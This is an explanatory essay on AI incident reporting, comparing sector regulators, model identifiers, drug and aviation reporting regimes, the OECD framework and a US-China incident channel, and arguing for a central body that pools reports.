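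The White House's Super Intelligence Force is the closest thing to a central body. Its four leaders run national intelligence, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the federal personnel office and the Pentagon's technology work, and none heads a health, transport, banking or education agency. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reports that the force adopted its charter on 15 October and commissioned a study of AI risks from the president's science advisers. The meeting did not discuss new laws or rules. The headline of Deccan Chronicle's *White House AI Task Force Will Prevent 'Overregulation'* (2026) gives the force a different purpose, and Curi (2026), in *Inside Trump's new AI playbook*, writes that it must reconcile "fiercely divided Cabinet factions".

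Emil Michael, the vice chair, is building a system through which developers would warn the government of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (ways round a model's safeguards). These categories do not include errors such as a misread medical record. The survey of existing AI law that Michael promised for November does not seem to have appeared by 4 December. The Straits Times reported that he told a conference the aim was to give Americans confidence in the companies, and warned that otherwise "535 legislators" might write rules that killed the industry. A good survey would also have shown which failures of a general-purpose model no agency covers.

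### Britain's existing regulators

Britain has no general AI law. A 2023 white paper set out five principles, including safety, fairness and accountability, and left existing regulators to apply them within their own powers. The government later asked those regulators to publish their plans and provided £10 million to build their expertise.

This approach avoids waiting for a new agency. The medicines regulator can already investigate the clinic's software if it counts as a medical device, and the Financial Conduct Authority can question the bank. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 provides for inspectors who will examine incidents involving self-driving vehicles without assigning blame, which would give one sector something like an accident investigation board.

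Coordination between sector regulators is limited. The regulators of data protection, competition, communications and finance have worked together since 2020 in the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum. Of the regulators responsible for clinics, cars, banks and schools, only the bank regulator is a member. The AI Security Institute understands models better than any of these regulators, but it depends on developers' cooperation.

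### Weak signals without a common name

Suppose each of the four sector authorities normally receives four reports a month of AI tools misreading documents, but receives seven in the month after the update. Chance would produce seven or more in about one month in nine, so none has much reason to investigate. Together they have 28 reports where they would expect 16, and chance would produce at least that many only about once in 240 months.

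Combining the reports helps only if each one names the model. If each authority also received 36 similar reports a month about products built on other models, and couldn't tell which reports concerned which model, the combined total would be 172 against an expected 160. Chance alone would produce a surplus that large in about 18% of months, which is too often for it to be a useful warning.

Older sectors use standard codes so that different organizations can identify the same product. American cars have carried a standard 17-character identification number since 1981, so police, insurers and regulators all record the same code for the same car. Medical devices carry a unique device identifier, with a fixed part for the maker and model and a variable part that can include the batch or serial number. An AI identifier could have a fixed part for the developer and model and a variable part for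 the version, date and server settings. Software could attach the code to every answer, and the clinic or bank would copy it into a report without needing to understand it.

A model's identifying code must change whenever the model's behaviour might have changed. A GM engineer made crashes harder to explain by fitting a stronger ignition switch without changing the part number. Open-weight models need a different method. A cryptographic hash, a short code computed from a file, identifies exact copies because any alteration changes the hash. But if someone retrains the model, nobody can connect the new hash to the original unless that person records where the model came from. Deployers may also object that a label shows competitors which supplier they use, so the public label might show a code that only regulators can look up.

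European financial supervisors have a partial version of the necessary records. Since January 2025, banks and insurers in the EU have had to keep a register of their contracts with technology suppliers. Supervisors used the registers to find suppliers that many firms depend on, and in November 2025 they named 19 as critical, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. With a similar register across sectors, the clinic's regulator could at least see that the bank used the same model.

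Regulators also need to count the same kind of event. Device regulators record malfunctions and injuries, vehicle regulators record crashes and defects, and financial regulators record complaints and outages, while most schools record nothing. Even the name of the technology now differs. Executive Order 14434 told American agencies to write "Super Intelligence" for "artificial intelligence" in specified official documents, according to STL.News' *DOJ AI Compliance Guidance Targets Corporate Risk* (2026). The legal definition is unchanged, so a database could easily treat the two terms as equivalent. Deciding whether a wrong school mark and a wrong medicine list belong in the same category is much harder.

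### How medicine and aviation joined their evidence

The World Health Organization's pool of drug reports began with ten countries and now holds more than 40 million reports from over 150. A centre in Uppsala, Sweden, has run it since 1978. Thalidomide made governments willing to set up the pool, which also relied on the international names for drug substances that the WHO had been publishing since 1953. With these names, reports from Australia and Denmark could refer to the same compound in the same way. Each member country has a national centre that collects reports and sends them on in a common format.

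Governments also gave up very little under the arrangement. The WHO's pooled reports can reveal a pattern, but each country decides whether to change a label or withdraw a drug. Sweden agreed to pay for the Uppsala centre, which removed a dispute over funding. Pooling does not make up for reports that doctors never file, and the countries that report most still have the most influence on the totals.

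Countries cooperate on individual aviation accidents under the Chicago Convention of 1944, which requires the country where an accident happens to open an inquiry. An annex first adopted in 1951 sets out how the inquiry works. The country where the accident happened leads it, and the countries that registered, operated, designed and built the aircraft may each send a representative, who can see the evidence. The annex also defines an accident and limits the purpose of an investigation to preventing others.

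After the Ethiopian Airlines crash in 2019, Ethiopia led the investigation, French investigators extracted the data from the flight recorders, and the American NTSB took part because Boeing had designed the aircraft. The American and French bodies later objected that Ethiopia's final report said too little about the pilots' actions. The rules had guaranteed both bodies access to the evidence, but they still disagreed with Ethiopia about it.

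Countries accepted these duties because their citizens fly on foreign-built aircraft and manufacturers need foreign governments to accept their aircraft. Governments that buy AI services from abroad have a similar interest, but the United States, home to most of the leading developers, has less to gain from giving foreign investigators access. Under an aviation-style rule, Australia would have led the inquiry into the breach of its Medicare portal, with a right to obtain OpenAI's logs through American investigators.

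### A common form and a line to Beijing

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) has done some of the preparatory work for AI incident reporting. In 2024 it defined an AI incident as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads directly or indirectly to harm, such as injury, disruption of critical infrastructure or a breach of rights. It called an event that could plausibly lead to such harm a "hazard". In February 2025 it published a common reporting framework with 29 items of information, seven of them mandatory for reports that use it.

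The OECD's definition would cover a patient hurt by the clinic's wrong summary, and probably the refused loan. But no country has to use the OECD's form, and its incident monitor relies on news coverage, which is unlikely to include a corrected school mark. The framework resembles the WHO's common format, but it has no national centres to fill it in. It would be most useful if governments added its items to their own compulsory forms and made the model's identifier one of the mandatory items.

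The United States and China have taken a narrower step. On 25 September 2026, after President Trump's summit with Xi Jinping, Washington announced a channel for AI incidents and a wider dialogue, Axios reported. Washington calls the talks a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and Beijing calls them a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". Such a channel suits a sudden emergency, such as an AI agent from one country attacking a power company in the other, when each side needs to know quickly whether the attack was deliberate, but it would not help combine weak signals.

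Nuclear safety offers a more developed model. Five months after the Chernobyl accident in 1986, governments adopted a convention that requires a country to notify others of an accident whose radioactive release could cross a border. The notice must include the accident's time, place and nature. An AI channel needs the same kind of agreed trigger. It also needs people willing to answer. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

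### Sector regulators or one AI body

One argument for leaving sector regulators in charge is that they understand the harm. The same error, such as a missing "not", is a nuisance in a draft email but may be lethal in a list of medicines, and a device regulator knows which records to check first. It also has inspectors, legal powers and hospitals that already report to it. Another argument is that a single agency would give industry a single target for lobbying. In The Capitol Forum's *The AI Industry Wants Out of the Law* (2026), the law professor Zephyr Teachout points out that AI companies have asked for a regulator devoted only to AI, along with an end to state laws. That is a good reason to scrutinize any company's proposal. The industry is divided, however, and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg reportedly told Trump that a national AI regulator was a flawed idea.

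That report comes from Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026), who make the opposite case in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*. They use "regulatory debt" to mean what builds up when governments apply laws written for other industries instead of passing suitable ones. They want Congress to create an expert agency to enforce safety testing and transparency, protect data and promote competition. They accept that state laws and executive action may be better than nothing, but criticise the export order against Anthropic as an informal fix. They also doubt that Hassabis's industry-funded body could work alone, because the financial body it is modelled on enforces laws passed by Congress and answers to a government agency.

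The most practical argument for a single body is that few people can test a frontier model, and 27 national authorities or a dozen American agencies can't each hire a team of them. A single body would also give developers one place to send data. But it would be easier to weaken politically. In 2010 Congress moved consumer-finance powers from seven agencies to a new bureau, and in 2025 the Trump administration stopped most of the bureau's work and tried to dismiss most of its staff. A president can weaken sector agencies too, but has to deal with them one by one.

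The United States looks unlikely to create a new agency soon. 80,000 Hours' *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* counts 56 Democratic senators and at least 250 Democratic representatives after November's elections. Overriding a veto takes 67 senators and 290 representatives, so Democrats would need 11 Republicans in the Senate and up to 40 in the House. The article, which favours strong rules, reports signs of veto-proof majorities for compulsory incident reporting to Congress.

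A central body could begin with a smaller job than regulating all AI. It would assign model identifiers, pool reports from sector agencies and question developers about patterns, while the agencies kept control over products. The FTC does something similar for fraud with its Consumer Sentinel database, which combines complaints from federal, state and private organisations and took in more than six million reports in 2024. The AI body would also need some power over developers, as the AI Office has in Europe, which a complaints database doesn't need. Without that power, it could find a fault in a model but have to ask four agencies to pursue four deployers.

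In the example, the central body would see 28 reports with the same identifier and ask the developer to compare the new version with the old one. The developer could restore the old version within a day or two. The sector regulators would then have the larger task of dealing with the errors already made. The device regulator would tell clinics to recheck every summary made since the update, and the financial supervisor would make the bank reopen its refusals. A shutdown order like the one against Fable 5, which removed the model worldwide, would also have stopped new errors, but it would have taken the software away from every other hospital and bank and left existing patient records uncorrected.
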